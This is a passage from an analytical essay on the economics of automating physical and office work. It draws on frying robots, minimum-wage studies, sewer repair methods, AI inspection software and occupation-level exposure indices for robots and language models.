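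Owners can also give workers other tasks in the time the robot frees. In a company statement quoted by The Robot Report, Dennis Lock, Miso's head of sales, said that Flippy can bring in $5,000 to $20,000 a month through lower costs and higher revenue, partly from "labor redeployment to higher-value tasks". The lower figure would not cover the robot's rent unless Lock had already subtracted it. Some of the extra revenue would also go toward buying more food. A robot that pays for itself by freeing workers for other tasks counts as deployment, but it has not reduced the number of cooks.

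Office software runs into the same problem, since a company can't cut half a programmer when a program does half of that programmer's tasks. But an office can more easily combine the time saved across workers into whole jobs. A large software company may have hundreds of programmers on related work, and most of that work can wait an hour or move to a colleague in another city. A chain's cooks are spread across thousands of kitchens with a few people on each shift, and a cook in one kitchen can't fill an order in another.

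### Copying a program and installing a robot

The yearly costs in the table depend on how many customers share the cost of developing the product. If development costs F, N sites buy it, and each site costs a further c to equip, then the cost per site is:

F/N + c

Developing Flippy cost $50 million, according to Fortune's 2022 report. That is about $3.6 million for each of the 14 robots in restaurants at the end of 2025, though it would be only $5,000 per restaurant if 10,000 restaurants used one. But every restaurant would still need an arm, space over the fryers, someone to install the robot, someone to clean it every night and a technician when it breaks. In 2025 Miso brought in another company, Roboworx, to do the field service for its national rollout, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Miso and Roboworx Team to Deliver Comprehensive Restaurant Automation Solutions* (2025).

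For software, c is mostly computing and customer support. A developer can sell the same program to every accounting office on the day it is finished, and can fix a fault once for all of them. Each office still adds some cost, because a large model uses computing every time it answers, and the office has to connect the program to its records and check its output. Checking also reduces H. If software saves a lawyer three hours of drafting but the lawyer spends two hours checking the draft, the net saving is one hour.

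Wages widen the gap between the two kinds of work. To break even, a machine must save a number of hours equal to its yearly cost divided by the hourly wage, w, so low wages make any machine harder to justify. The $200-a-month subscription pays for itself if it saves a $60-an-hour programmer 40 hours a year, or less than an hour a week. Flippy costs 27 times as much and saves the time of cooks who earn a quarter of the programmer's wage. On cost, employers therefore have more reason to try AI on programmers than robots on cooks, the reverse of the old expectation.

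Automation can be worthwhile even where wages are low if a company has many identical sites. A chain with thousands of similar kitchens can pay once to design a fitting for its standard fryer, and one technician can look after all its robots in a city. For the same reason, office software loses much of its advantage if each company needs its own version.

### How much of the exposed work is worth automating

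In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated how much this matters for computer vision, software that interprets images. They searched O*NET and found 414 tasks in US businesses that such software might do, such as checking that a tray holds the right items. These tasks accounted for 1.6 percent of the pay in those businesses.

The researchers asked people who knew each job how accurate the work had to be, then estimated the cost of a system that accurate. They assumed the system would last five years and cost $1.765 million in engineering to build and $242,840 a year to maintain, plus data and computing. For each firm, they compared the total with the pay of the people doing the task. The tasks worth automating accounted for only 23 percent of the pay for exposed tasks.

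Svanberg and colleagues' example of a poor candidate is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients for spoilage takes up about 6 percent of a baker's work, so a camera system could save about $14,400 a year. Even the cheapest system they considered, which assumes free data and computing, costs $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain. At their 5 percent interest rate, the break-even formula gives a yearly cost of about $161,000. A dozen such bakeries would have to share the system to break even, or about 46 with the full engineering costs.

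Svanberg and colleagues put the cost of running the software at about 40 cents for an hour on a rented graphics chip, a tiny share of the total. Most of the cost comes from building a separate system for each employer, so even a company with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If a single system did each task for the whole country, tasks that account for 88 percent of the exposed pay would be worth automating. The researchers doubted that this would happen soon, because selling to thousands of firms is slow and many firms keep their data private.

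Two years later, several of the same researchers returned to the question in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026). In their model, firms choose how accurate a system to buy, and people do whatever the system cannot. The last few points of accuracy are by far the most expensive, so firms often do best to buy a less accurate system. For a simple yes-or-no judgement, a small system replaced 80 percent of the labour in the model, and a larger one, with four times the data and a network 20 times the size, replaced 91 percent. For sorting images into 500 categories, the small system replaced 35 percent and the larger one 75 percent.

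When each firm had to develop its own system, 10.8 percent of exposed pay was worth automating. Full automation made up 2.4 points of that and partial automation 8.4. Over 99.99 percent of firms would automate nothing, since most firms are small. When all the firms in an industry group shared a system, 96.7 percent of exposed pay was worth automating. The difference between the earlier 23 percent and this 10.8 percent does not show a trend over time, because the two models estimate costs differently and the later one counts only the part of each task that the system takes over.

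Both models probably overstate the savings in small firms, because they treat any fraction of a worker's time as money saved. Six percent of five bakers' time is less than a third of one baker's, so the bakery would still employ all five. But the cost of developing a custom system is becoming less relevant. Svanberg and colleagues acknowledged that better general models would reduce it, though they did not expect such models to replace specialised ones entirely. The general models that Kelly and colleagues tested in 2026 answered most questions about pictures with no custom training. Where that is accurate enough, a bakery can avoid spending $165,000 and instead pay something closer to a subscription fee, though a worker would still have to remove the bad flour.

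### Minimum wages and machines

If expensive labour makes machines worthwhile, employers should automate more after a rise in the minimum wage. Lordan and Neumark (2018), in *People versus machines*, looked for this effect in US survey data from 1980 to 2015. They identified jobs in which employers might easily replace workers with machines, such as packing boxes or operating a sewing machine, and tracked how many low-skilled workers held them as states raised their minimum wages.

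American Experiment's *Why robots support a higher minimum wage* summarises Lordan and Neumark's finding that a $1 rise in the minimum wage reduced the automatable share of low-skilled employment by 0.43 percentage points on average and by about one point in manufacturing. Low-skilled workers in these jobs also became more likely to end up out of work or in a worse job, and older ones in manufacturing did especially badly. Lordan and Neumark found some evidence that higher-skilled workers gained. One would expect this pattern from automation, but their data recorded people's jobs rather than employers' purchases, so a factory that moved its sewing abroad would look the same as one that bought a machine.

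*Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors, linked factories' imports of industrial robots to US Census records from 1992 to 2021 and compared similar firms on either side of state borders. A 10 percent higher minimum wage raised robot adoption by roughly 8 percent of its average level. Researchers in China and Germany found similar effects, according to Fortune (2026). This is good evidence that wages influence factories' robot purchases. However, the US paper did not measure what happened to the workers, and it notes that firms that adopt robots sometimes go on to employ more people.

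McDonald's restaurants facing higher minimum wages, however, did not adopt touchscreen ordering any faster. They raised prices instead, by nearly enough to cover the increase in labour costs. Ashenfelter and Jurajda (2022) report this in *Minimum Wages, Wages, and Price Pass-Through*, using wages and Big Mac prices they collected from almost every US McDonald's between 2016 and 2020.

The break-even formula suggests why. Even at $7.25 an hour, a $5,000 kiosk has to save only half an hour of labour a day to break even, so it is worth buying at almost any local wage. A robot that has to save nine hours a day at $20 an hour is a doubtful purchase even in a high-wage state. A higher wage changes the decision only for machines whose costs fall in between, and factories may have more of those to choose from.

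### California's $20 fast-food wage

In April 2024, California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. The law covered more than half a million workers, and economists have argued about its effects ever since.

Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, found no job losses. According to Rogelberg, Reich combined payroll data and job advertisements with DoorDash menu prices and mobile-phone locations, which showed how many people came to work. Capital & Main adds that Reich counted people as workers only if they stayed in a restaurant for more than four hours. That would miss short shifts, and the count would not change if a restaurant cut everyone from eight hours to six.

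*Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) used two sets of government employment data to estimate how many jobs California would have had without the law. *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) used the same data sources and found much smaller losses. It reports the effect as an own-wage elasticity, the percentage change in employment for each 1 percent that the policy adds to pay. The table converts this into a change in jobs.

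| Study | Effect on pay | Effect on jobs | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reich, Berkeley | Up 11% | No reduction | Up about 1.5% |
| Clemens and colleagues | Up about 8% | Down 1.5% or 3% after one year, about 3.5% after two | Up 3.3–3.6% |
| Dube | Up about 7% | Down about 1.3%, or 0.3% with a reweighted comparison | Not estimated |

The price estimate in the second row comes from a companion paper, *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared restaurant prices in four Californian metropolitan areas with those in 17 elsewhere.

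Much of the disagreement over jobs is about what would have happened in California without the law. Dube's larger estimate uses a conventional comparison between California and other places, while the smaller one gives more weight to places where fast-food employment had followed a similar path to California's before 2024. Across 32 versions of the analysis, Dube's elasticities ranged from −0.29 to +0.26, so even the direction of the estimated effect depends on the method. A small loss of jobs seems more likely than a large one or none, particularly since Clemens and colleagues found nearly the same decline in both datasets after two years.

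None of these studies measured whether machines replaced staff, and the best argument that machines mostly did not is indirect. *The CA Minimum Wage Increase* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, points out that the findings of the two papers by Clemens and colleagues are consistent. Given how diners usually respond to prices, the price increases imply that fast-food restaurants sold about 4 percent less. An earlier version of the jobs paper estimated that employment fell by about 3.2 percent, or 18,000 jobs. If robots had replaced many workers, employment should have fallen by more than sales.

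However, the sales figure is a calculation, not a count of burgers sold. Clemens and colleagues also think some of the price increase may reflect changes in how restaurants produce food, which could include new machines.

Owen and colleagues come closest to describing machines replacing workers. They interviewed restaurant managers in Santa Cruz in late 2024 and found a Taco Bell where customers could order indoors only at kiosks. Management at a Bay Area Burger King confirmed that the AI taking drive-through orders was meant to replace a member of staff. Over a year, average employee hours at one franchisee's restaurants fell from 61 to 48 a day. But the franchisee was also raising prices, and may have needed fewer hours because customers were ordering less. The study has no comparable restaurants outside California, so it can't separate the effect of automation from that of lower demand.

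Other accounts have the same weakness. The law firm Proskauer (2025) cites a report by the consultancy Berkeley Research Group that California's fast-food restaurants lost 10,700 jobs between June 2023 and June 2024 and were using more automation. Ten of those 12 months came before the new wage took effect. Reason (2025) describes Harshraj Ghai, an owner of 180 restaurants, who capped workers' hours and sped up the introduction of kiosks and AI. His case is good evidence that the wage influenced some owners' plans. But CNN (2024) reported that restaurants were already automating in states where the minimum wage had not risen, so California's restaurants would have installed some of these machines anyway.

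Restaurants can also cut jobs without automating the work. Owen and colleagues mention two Pizza Hut franchisees who announced in December 2023 that they would lay off all their delivery drivers and use services such as DoorDash. People still deliver the pizzas, but they no longer work for the restaurant.

California's law was also a weaker test of automation than it appears. It raised the minimum from $16 to $20 an hour, or 25 percent, but many restaurants already paid more than $16, so average pay rose by only 7 to 11 percent. For an owner whose labour costs went from $18 to $20 an hour, the work Flippy has to save to break even fell from just under ten hours a day to just under nine.

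## Sewer repair and other skilled trades

A frying robot works at the same fryers every day, so its owner can at least estimate how many hours of work it will save. This would be much harder to estimate for a sewer-repair robot, because the next broken pipe could be under a lawn, a road or a kitchen floor. Both jobs require hand-eye coordination, so the case for expecting machines to replace the cook first depends on this difference between the workplaces.

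### The burger manager who became a plumber

In 1981 Roger Wakefield was 16 and managing a hamburger restaurant in Texas. His best friend warned him that robots would make jobs like theirs redundant, and suggested plumbing because robots would never be able to do it. More than 40 years later, Wakefield told WHYY in *Why trade jobs like plumbing are safe from A.I.* that he had yet to see a robot even attempt his work.

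Nikhil Krishnaswamy, a computer scientist at Colorado State University, told WHYY that robots do well in warehouses because people can map them in advance. A plumber, by contrast, might go from a cramped old house with rusty pipes to a new flat. Even a rule as simple as turning right to tighten depends on where the plumber is lying relative to the pipe. Krishnaswamy thought robots probably could fix the plumbing in office buildings if people tore the buildings down and rebuilt them to a plan machines could follow. He also considered having plumbers wear cameras to collect training data, but wondered whether it would be easier to pay a plumber.

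His doubts about data are much less convincing now that Figure buys video of household chores in bulk. The point about buildings has held up better, since most of the object-handling robots that Rivière and Denain found in commercial use were in controlled settings.

Others had made the same distinction earlier. Fortune (2016) gave the highest potential for automation to physical work in predictable settings, which took up almost a fifth of US working time. Six years after his paper with Osborne, Carl Benedikt Frey told the US broadcaster PBS that jobs in homes were harder to automate.

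The best-known version of the advice to learn a trade rests on a weaker argument. NDTV's *Geoffrey Hinton, Godfather of AI, Warns These Jobs Will Vanish* quotes Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying in June 2025 that AI would take a long time to match people at physical manipulation, so "a good bet would be to be a plumber". Burger flipping also requires physical manipulation, so this reasoning alone would make it a good bet too.

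### A repair from blockage to backfill

A sewer main runs under the street between manholes, and a narrower pipe called a lateral connects each building to it. When drains back up, the repairer first has to locate the fault. Traditionally, they push a cable down the pipe, pull it out and look at what has stuck to it. According to *Tank Servicer/Sewer Pipe Cleaner* (2021), a job guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), mud, roots and grease are signs of a broken or clogged line. The length of cable in the pipe shows where to dig. A motor can turn the cable, but the repairer still has to interpret what comes out on it.

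For a better view, an operator drives a remote-controlled camera crawler along the pipe and records each defect's distance along the pipe, its position around the pipe (as on a clock face) and how much of the cross-section it takes up. The operator chooses from over 200 coding variations, according to *Artificial intelligence for sewer systems from a PACP™ perspective* (2023), a paper from NASSCO, the trade association that runs the North American coding standard.

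Inspection cameras can't always reach the fault in a sewer line. Hackaday's *DIY Pipe Inspector Goes Where No Bot Has Gone Before* (2024) describes a 50-year-old house whose sewer kept backing up. Somebody had rerouted the line through a 120-degree bend, and the inspection company's camera could not see past it. A hobbyist built a robot short enough to make the turn.

Crews often have to clean a sewer pipe with high-pressure water and cutting tools before anyone can inspect or repair it. They can't tell beforehand how much work the cleaning will take. Iowa DOT's *Section 2549. Pipe, Culvert, and Manhole Cleaning and Rehabilitation*, a state specification for contractors, defines heavy cleaning as an unlimited number of passes. An engineer may then watch the inspection video and decide which places need a separate repair, as in a public contract listed by BidNet Direct.

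If the crew has to dig, an excavator can move most of the earth, but the EPA guide still lists digging out sewer lines with shovels. The crew also has to watch for whatever else is underground. In a Norfolk, Virginia, project described in EPA's *Trenchless Sewer Rehabilitation* (1999), workers found numerous abandoned utility lines that were missing from both city and private records. They also had to coordinate with the relocation of an electrical substation.

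Once the pipe is exposed, the repairer cuts out the damaged section, lifts the pieces from the trench and joins in new pipe with sleeves, according to CareerPlanner's *Septic Tank Servicers and Sewer Pipe Cleaners*. The repairer cuts with power tools but has to judge where the sound pipe begins and how to fit the new section to the old pipe, which may have shifted or worn out of shape. Before filling the trench, the repairer checks that the joints are tight, because fixing a leak afterwards means digging again. The repairer then packs the soil with powered tampers.

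### A liner instead of a trench

Contractors can often avoid most of this digging and fitting by building a new pipe inside the old one. The usual method, cured-in-place lining, has been common for over 50 years, according to NASSCO's *Pipe Rehabilitation*. The crew cleans the pipe and diverts the sewage, then feeds a fabric tube soaked in resin through a manhole. Water or air pressure turns the tube inside out as it moves forward, pressing the resin-coated side against the old wall. Heat then hardens the resin. EPA reports that one installation can cover up to 900 metres.

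The EPA says lining and similar methods reduce underground labour and usually take less time than digging, though it gives no figure for the hours saved. In Heidenau, Germany, a sewer under the river Elbe could be out of service for no more than 12 days. A crew finished the job in eight by pulling a temporarily narrowed plastic pipe through the old one.

Pressure pushes the liner against the whole wall at once, so nobody has to bring a tool to each crack, and the old pipe serves as the mould, so nobody has to align a new section with it. The process therefore doesn't need to imitate a plumber's hands. It also takes place somewhere more predictable, because the inside of a sewer is a tube that leads from one manhole to the next, while what lies in the ground above is hard to predict. Some of the variety that made the repair look unsuitable for a machine came from digging.

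Lining still leaves people plenty to do. The liner covers the openings where laterals join the main, so the crew has to find them, often by looking for dimples in the liner, and cut them open. The contract on BidNet Direct requires dye or flush tests to identify which laterals are still in use. Residents usually have to stop using their drains for 24 hours, and somebody has to arrange that with them. Some pipes still have to be dug up, for example to change their slope, and a badly installed liner can be difficult to fix.

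Remote-controlled cutters were the typical way to reopen laterals in 1999, almost two decades before Flippy flipped its first burger in a restaurant. The EPA's comparison of repair methods, which used 1995 data, included robotic repair of single defects in pipes 8 to 30 inches wide. The cutters let an operator work in places they can't reach by hand, but the work still depends on the operator's judgement.

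Newer machines are meant to do more. Hackaday's *Robots Want The Jobs You Can't Do* (2025) describes a pipe robot that sprays a fast-hardening resin from a spinning nozzle. In eight hours it can inspect about nine miles of pipe or repair 1.8 miles. In October 2026, European engineers were still developing a sewer robot through PIPEON, a $9 million EU-funded project. In their Wall Street Journal video report, *The Tiny Robot Designed to Solve a Massive Underground Crisis*, Downs and Finnegan (2026) say the robot should detect problems and "potentially address" them, which is still some way from a robot that repairs sewers.

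### Software that reads the inspection video

Labelling defects in sewer video looks like an ideal task for machine learning, since cities have years of footage that inspectors have labelled. *Sewer-ML*, a dataset by Haurum and Moeslund (2021), contains 1.3 million images from 75,618 inspections, labelled by professional inspectors.

The main score on this dataset combines precision P, the share of reported defects that are real, with recall R, the share of real defects that the program reports:

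F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

The formula penalises missed defects more than false alarms. A program that finds 90 percent of defects but is right in only half its reports scores 78 percent, while one that finds half the defects and is right in 90 percent of its reports scores 55 percent. The benchmark also weights each type of defect by the harm it can cause. Cracks, breaks and collapses have a weight of 1, roots 0.36 and settled dirt 0.08.

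The best program in 2021 scored 55.1 percent on identifying defects and 90.9 percent on a separate measure of recognising normal pipe. By September 2026 the best program had reached 65.7 and 92.7 percent, according to *Vision Transformer-Based Multi-Level Feature Fusion for Multi-Label Sewer Defect Classification* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Programs are evidently much better at recognising normal pipe than at identifying defects, so they are more useful for choosing which footage a person should watch than for writing the final report.

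A bigger model may not help much. Fang and colleagues also built a smaller model, with about 5 percent as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and it did equally well on defects. Inconsistent labels may be part of the problem. The trade magazine American Infrastructure notes that even experienced, certified operators interpret the same pipe differently, so a program whose labels match one inspector's will score lower on images another inspector labelled. The benchmark also leaves out part of the operator's job, because it tests only whether a program can identify the defects in a picture, not how far along the pipe they are or how severe.

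In practice, people check the software's work. In 2023 NASSCO had not certified any AI system for every code in its standard, and suggested having an operator correct the software's first pass. SewerAI, which sells such software, advertises coding that is six times faster but says a certified technician reviews every result. *Why AI Defect Coding Is the Next Essential Tool in Sewer Inspection* (2026), in the trade magazine Municipal Sewer & Water, presents the software as a way to get more from each inspection, not as a replacement for inspectors.

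Houston uses AI to check the sewer inspection videos its contractors submit, including the camera's speed, the distance counter and the operator's certificate. Eric Sullivan, who works for SewerAI, reports in Trenchless Technology's *Leveraging AI for Sewer Inspection QA/QC* that failed submissions fell from nearly 50 a month to an average of 22, and that the city saved more than $1 million. His figures cover about 28,000 inspections in a year, so the failure rate fell from roughly 2 percent to 1 percent. A Houston official said the system reduced the hours staff spent on coding and review, which is better evidence that it saves labour.

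### Whether the information steps went first

In sewer repair, machines changed the physical work first. Lining and remote-controlled cutters were routine by the end of the 1990s, while Houston began using AI for its inspections only in 2021. Engineers changed the physical work without needing a robot that could dig and fit pipe, so a prediction based on how hard each task is for a computer would have got the order wrong.

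The order of automation is different for tasks that machines do in much the same way as people. Software can already label a picture or write an invoice with little guidance, but no robot in general use can go to an unfamiliar house and replace a broken pipe. Wakefield says that plumbers at big companies now carry tablets for estimates and billing. *Whose job is safe from AI?* (Harford, 2025) makes a similar point about gardeners, who may have less use for a robot weeder than for an AI secretary to write emails to their clients. These tools can save a tradesperson an evening of paperwork, but they don't do the physical work.

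### Gao and Huang's study of steps

A single exposure score for plumbers hides this difference. Gao and Huang (2026) tried to reveal it in *The atomic structure of work* by dividing 1,961 O*NET work activities into 15,817 steps. In their example of a burst pipe, the plumber takes the call, chooses tools, travels, reassures the customer, finds the leak, cuts out the damaged section, fits and seals the new one, tests it, collects payment and files the record.

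Four language models wrote the lists of steps, read one another's drafts and voted on the best version, and three stronger models settled most disputes. Software then grouped the steps by their wording. Language models had also rated each activity for how well AI could do it and how risky that would be. A high risk rating ruled out automation, however capable the AI was. On a scale from 0 to 1, activities that were mainly physical work with tools averaged 0.054, and planning and design averaged 0.499.

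Gao and Huang compared their results with earlier ratings, using slightly finer groups. The scales differ, so only the order within each column can be compared.

| Kind of work | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | GPT-4 ratings, 2023 | Gao and Huang, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring equipment | 0.654 | 0.214 | 0.035 |
| Physical work with tools | 0.703 | 0.086 | 0.058 |
| Planning and design | 0.287 | 0.497 | 0.504 |
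| Analysing data | 0.340 | 0.543 | 0.601 |

Physical work with tools went from being rated the most exposed of these groups to nearly the least. Gao and Huang acknowledge that part of this reversal comes from differences in what the ratings measure. Frey and Osborne included mobile robots, whereas the later ratings concern generative AI, and some of them count physical tasks as unexposed by definition. A low score on the later ratings is therefore weak evidence about how soon robots will improve.

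The method has other weaknesses. The models generated the lists of steps without observations of anyone doing the work, and written steps tend to miss the small adjustments that make up much of a trade. Three independent people rated a sample of the lists as nearly complete, but they were also judging descriptions rather than the work itself. The lists also don't include how long each step takes, so filing a record counts as much as an hour of cutting and fitting. All the activities come from a US database.

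Monitoring equipment and analysing data started out in the same group, because people describe both with words such as "inspect" and "examine". Sewer inspection seems to have moved from monitoring equipment towards analysing data. A repairer looking at mud on a cable has to be at the site, but once a camera has filmed a pipe, a program anywhere can examine the pictures.

Gao and Huang summarise their view in an equation for how far machines can replace a job:

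S = Σ ω_k × Ψ_k × Γ_k

For each type of skill k, such as language or physical action, ω is its share of the job's steps, Ψ is how well machines perform it, and Γ is how much risk institutions will accept in using them. The equation organises the argument and is not fitted to data. The paper predicts that Ψ will change with each generation of technology and treats ω as more durable. If robots improved enough, physical work could become highly exposed again.

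Lining is a problem for this approach because it changed ω. Contractors found a method that mostly avoids digging, cutting and fitting, while machines got no better at those steps. Gao and Huang accept that the content of jobs changes over time, but a forecast that scores today's steps one by one will miss a method that makes them unnecessary.

### How safe the trades are

In much of the United States, plumbers and electricians need a licence, which gives them some protection from automation even if robots match their dexterity. But a licensed plumber may still be able to use a robot, and might supervise several, in which case the rule would protect the plumber's job better than the helper's. Sewer inspection already works in a similar way. In Houston, certified staff review and approve the AI's findings before the system sends an alert about a collapsed pipe.

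Liability could hold automation back for longer. Drilling crews sometimes run a gas line through a sewer by accident, which engineers call a cross bore. A worker clearing roots from the sewer can later cut into the gas line and cause an explosion. NASSCO lists finding cross bores as a use for AI, but a contractor who relied on the software alone would be liable for any it missed.

Small, scattered jobs also make a robot harder to pay for. The hypothetical $50,000 machine costs $19,190 a year to own. If it replaces labour at $40 an hour, it has to save 480 hours a year to cover that cost, or three hours at each of 160 houses. If the crew spends an hour at every house unloading, positioning and cleaning it, the net saving falls to two hours per house and the machine has to be used at 240 houses a year, about one every working day. Higher pay in the trades makes machines more attractive, but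 the time between jobs cancels some of that advantage. Lining equipment, by contrast, can treat hundreds of metres of pipe each time a crew sets it up.

Builders can avoid some of the variety by assembling pipes or wiring in a workshop and delivering them finished. Explore the Trades, which promotes careers in plumbing, heating and electrical work, says people still do most of this prefabrication because the volumes are seldom large enough to justify robots. A builder putting up thousands of identical flats might need enough of it. On building sites, robots have the most potential for picking up and placing things, according to a McKinsey report covered by Construction Briefing. That is closer to a labourer's work than to an electrician's.

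Prefabrication threatens the jobs of installers more than those of repairers. The United States has an estimated 800,000 miles of public sewers and 500,000 miles of laterals, and a factory cannot standardise pipes that are already in the ground.

AI might also weaken tradespeople's bargaining position without replacing any physical work. WHYY found that ChatGPT could already give a fairly competent guide to fixing a pipe, and NASSCO suggests using AI to train new inspectors on pipe types they haven't coded before. If such advice lets less experienced workers do more, employers may pay less for experience. A wrong diagnosis can still lead to digging in the wrong place, so AI is likely to help more with routine faults than with unusual cases such as a hidden bend in the pipe.

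Reality Is Malleable's unsigned essay *Why Trades are Not Safe from AI and Robotics* predicts that office workers who lose their jobs will crowd into trade schools and apprenticeships, where employers could then offer worse terms. The mechanism is plausible and doesn't depend on robots doing trade work. But in April 2026, Municipal Sewer & Water described the opposite problem in sewer inspection, where the workforce was ageing faster than employers could replace it.

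## What the data show about office work and physical work

In 2026, several groups published figures for every occupation, which let researchers compare office work with physical work across a whole economy. The figures show that programmers use language models heavily and that robots still cost more than people for almost all physical work. They are much less clear about whether either technology has changed how many people have jobs.

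### Scoring robots that do not exist yet

*How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) scores 774 US occupations for their exposure to robots. The researchers compiled a list of 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects, crossing terrain and sensing force, from 78 documents about robotics. O*NET describes each occupation by 52 human abilities, such as manual dexterity and written comprehension. A language model rated how closely each capability relates to each ability, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (strongly related). It rated every pair 20 times, five times each as a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer and a safety inspector. The researchers averaged the ratings and divided by four to put them on a scale from 0 to 1.

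If X_ca is the result for capability c and ability a, adding up the 16 capabilities gives a total for each ability:

R_a = Σ_c X_ca

An ability gets a high total if many robot capabilities bear on it. Spatial orientation, which means knowing where you are in relation to the things around you, scored highest, at 11.75 out of a possible 16. Manual dexterity scored 7.00, originality 2.17 and written expression 0.31. An occupation's robotics exposure (ROE) is the average of these totals, weighted by how much the occupation o needs each ability:

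ROE_o = Σ_a (R_a × w_oa) ÷ Σ_a w_oa

The weight w_oa is the product of two O*NET ratings, the ability's importance to the job (divided by 5) and the level of ability the job requires (divided by 7). Suppose a job needs only manual dexterity, with a weight of 0.4, and written expression, with a weight of 0.1. Its exposure is (7.00 × 0.4 + 0.31 × 0.1) ÷ 0.5, or about 5.7. With the weights swapped, it would be about 1.6.

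Finally, the researchers rescaled the scores so that the average occupation scores 0 and one unit is a standard deviation, a measure of how much occupations differ. They compared the results with a similar index of exposure to language models, which Seamans had built with Edward Felten and Manav Raj.

| Job family | Exposure to robots | Exposure to language models |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
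| Installation, maintenance and repair | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.22 | −0.77 |
| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Computing and mathematics | −1.11 | 1.45 |

The two indices rank the 22 job families in almost exactly opposite orders, with a rank correlation of −0.93. This is partly arithmetic, because both indices are weighted averages over human abilities, and a job with more weight on reading and writing must have less on lifting and balancing. If robots relate mostly to one group of abilities and language models to the other, the two orders will be nearly reversed however good or bad either technology is.

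The computing row also covers only about 200,000 of the several million people who work in computing, because the researchers dropped 92 occupation codes that did not match between the two indices.

Construction ranks first because the researchers told the language model to assume that the robot already had each capability, and to ignore cost, reliability and what present-day robots can do. The US classification puts plumbers and sewer-pipe cleaners in the construction family, so on this measure sewer repair belongs to a more exposed family than fast-food cooking. The 52 abilities do not cover whether the workplace is the same every day or whether anyone knows what is in the pipe.

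In this index, a job's exposure rises with the physical skill it needs. Frey and Osborne, by contrast, treated manual dexterity as an obstacle to automation, and Schaal's instructions gave significant physical handling the lowest possible mark on one of his four properties. These indices could therefore rank construction in opposite places even if their makers agreed about what robots can do.

Sartor and colleagues call their score an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work. Another reason for caution is that the formula adds capabilities together. When the researchers deleted grasping and handling from the list, occupations moved by only 1.5 percentile points in the ranking on average, even though a robot that could not grip anything would be useless in a kitchen. The researchers acknowledge that the index cannot represent tasks that need several capabilities at once,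 and nearly everything a cook does is a task of that kind.

The ranking seems fairly robust. Occupation scores from a second language model correlated at 0.98 with the first model's. When the researchers surveyed people about a sample of the pairs, the model reproduced people's ordering but its scores were at a different level, so the index shows which jobs are more exposed but not how exposed they are.

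In the index, exposure to robots is higher in occupations with lower pay (a rank correlation of −0.42), lower education requirements (−0.71) and less need for creative abilities (−0.85). Exposure to language models tends to rise with all three. If robots become as capable as their developers hope, they will mostly affect low-paid workers, as people used to expect, but the index does not show when this would happen.

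### Scoring robots that exist

Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff asked in Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) whether robots can do each job task today. They concluded that robots can do about three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, which make up 34 percent of all working hours, but mostly in limited settings.

최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, a Korean news report on the study, explains that the researchers distinguished three kinds of setting. Robots can do some tasks only in a place designed for them, such as an assembly line. They can do others in a reasonably orderly place, such as a warehouse, and a few in unpredictable places, such as public roads. The estimate that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks includes those they can do only in the first kind of place, which explains how it can be so high when robots fail so often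 in tests. Most employers do not have such a place, and neither do homeowners who need a broken sewer repaired.

Repair work ranks much lower when exposure is judged by what existing robots can do. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff rated driving and warehouse jobs as highly exposed, but not general repair or nursing, because present-day robots can do little of that work even in highly controlled environments. Sartor and colleagues, by contrast, gave installation, maintenance and repair one of the highest scores of any job family. The difference roughly reflects the gap between what robot developers are promising and what they have shown.

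Legate-Yang and Massenkoff also found that robots compete with human labour on cost for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. According to 최, robots can do 97 percent of the work in packing jobs and are competitive on cost there. Robots can also weld, but a welder moves large parts, climbs ladders and inspects the finished work too, and automating all of that would cost about five times as much as paying the person. Similarly, a restaurant that buys a frying robot still needs somebody to assemble the burgers.

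Even if robot prices were 20 percent lower, robots would be cost-competitive for physical tasks making up only about 0.8 percent of working hours. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff calculated that if prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. The past rate is about 3 percent a year, according to 최, so by then robots would cost roughly 30 percent of what they do now. Nobody can know whether prices will follow that trend for so long, but the current share is at least a rough measurement, and it is very low.

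These figures are the best available evidence on the cost of automating physical work as a whole, but they leave out some of the automation that restaurants have bought. The study defines robots as autonomous physical machines that sense and act, which presumably excludes ordering kiosks and drive-through voice systems because they don't move anything. The study did not estimate a comparable cost for office work, so the case there still depends on comparing the price of software with the wages of the people whose time it saves.

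### Whether workers would accept a model's output

Exposure scores for language models have the same basic weakness as those for robots, because they measure how well abilities match rather than assess finished work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had models do the work and asked people with experience of the job to grade it.

The researchers started with O*NET tasks and kept those for which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, estimated that a language model could save at least 10 percent of the time. This removed purely physical tasks. They wrote two realistic examples of each remaining task and gave each example to five models from a pool of more than 40. Evaluators scored the answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see them. A 1 meant starting from scratch, and a 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without editing. The March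 2026 results came from more than 17,000 evaluations of over 3,000 tasks.

About 60 percent of the answers scored 7 or higher. Success fell as tasks got longer, but surprisingly slowly. The researchers fitted this curve, where p is the chance of an acceptable answer and T is the time the task takes a person:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α + β × log₁₀(T)

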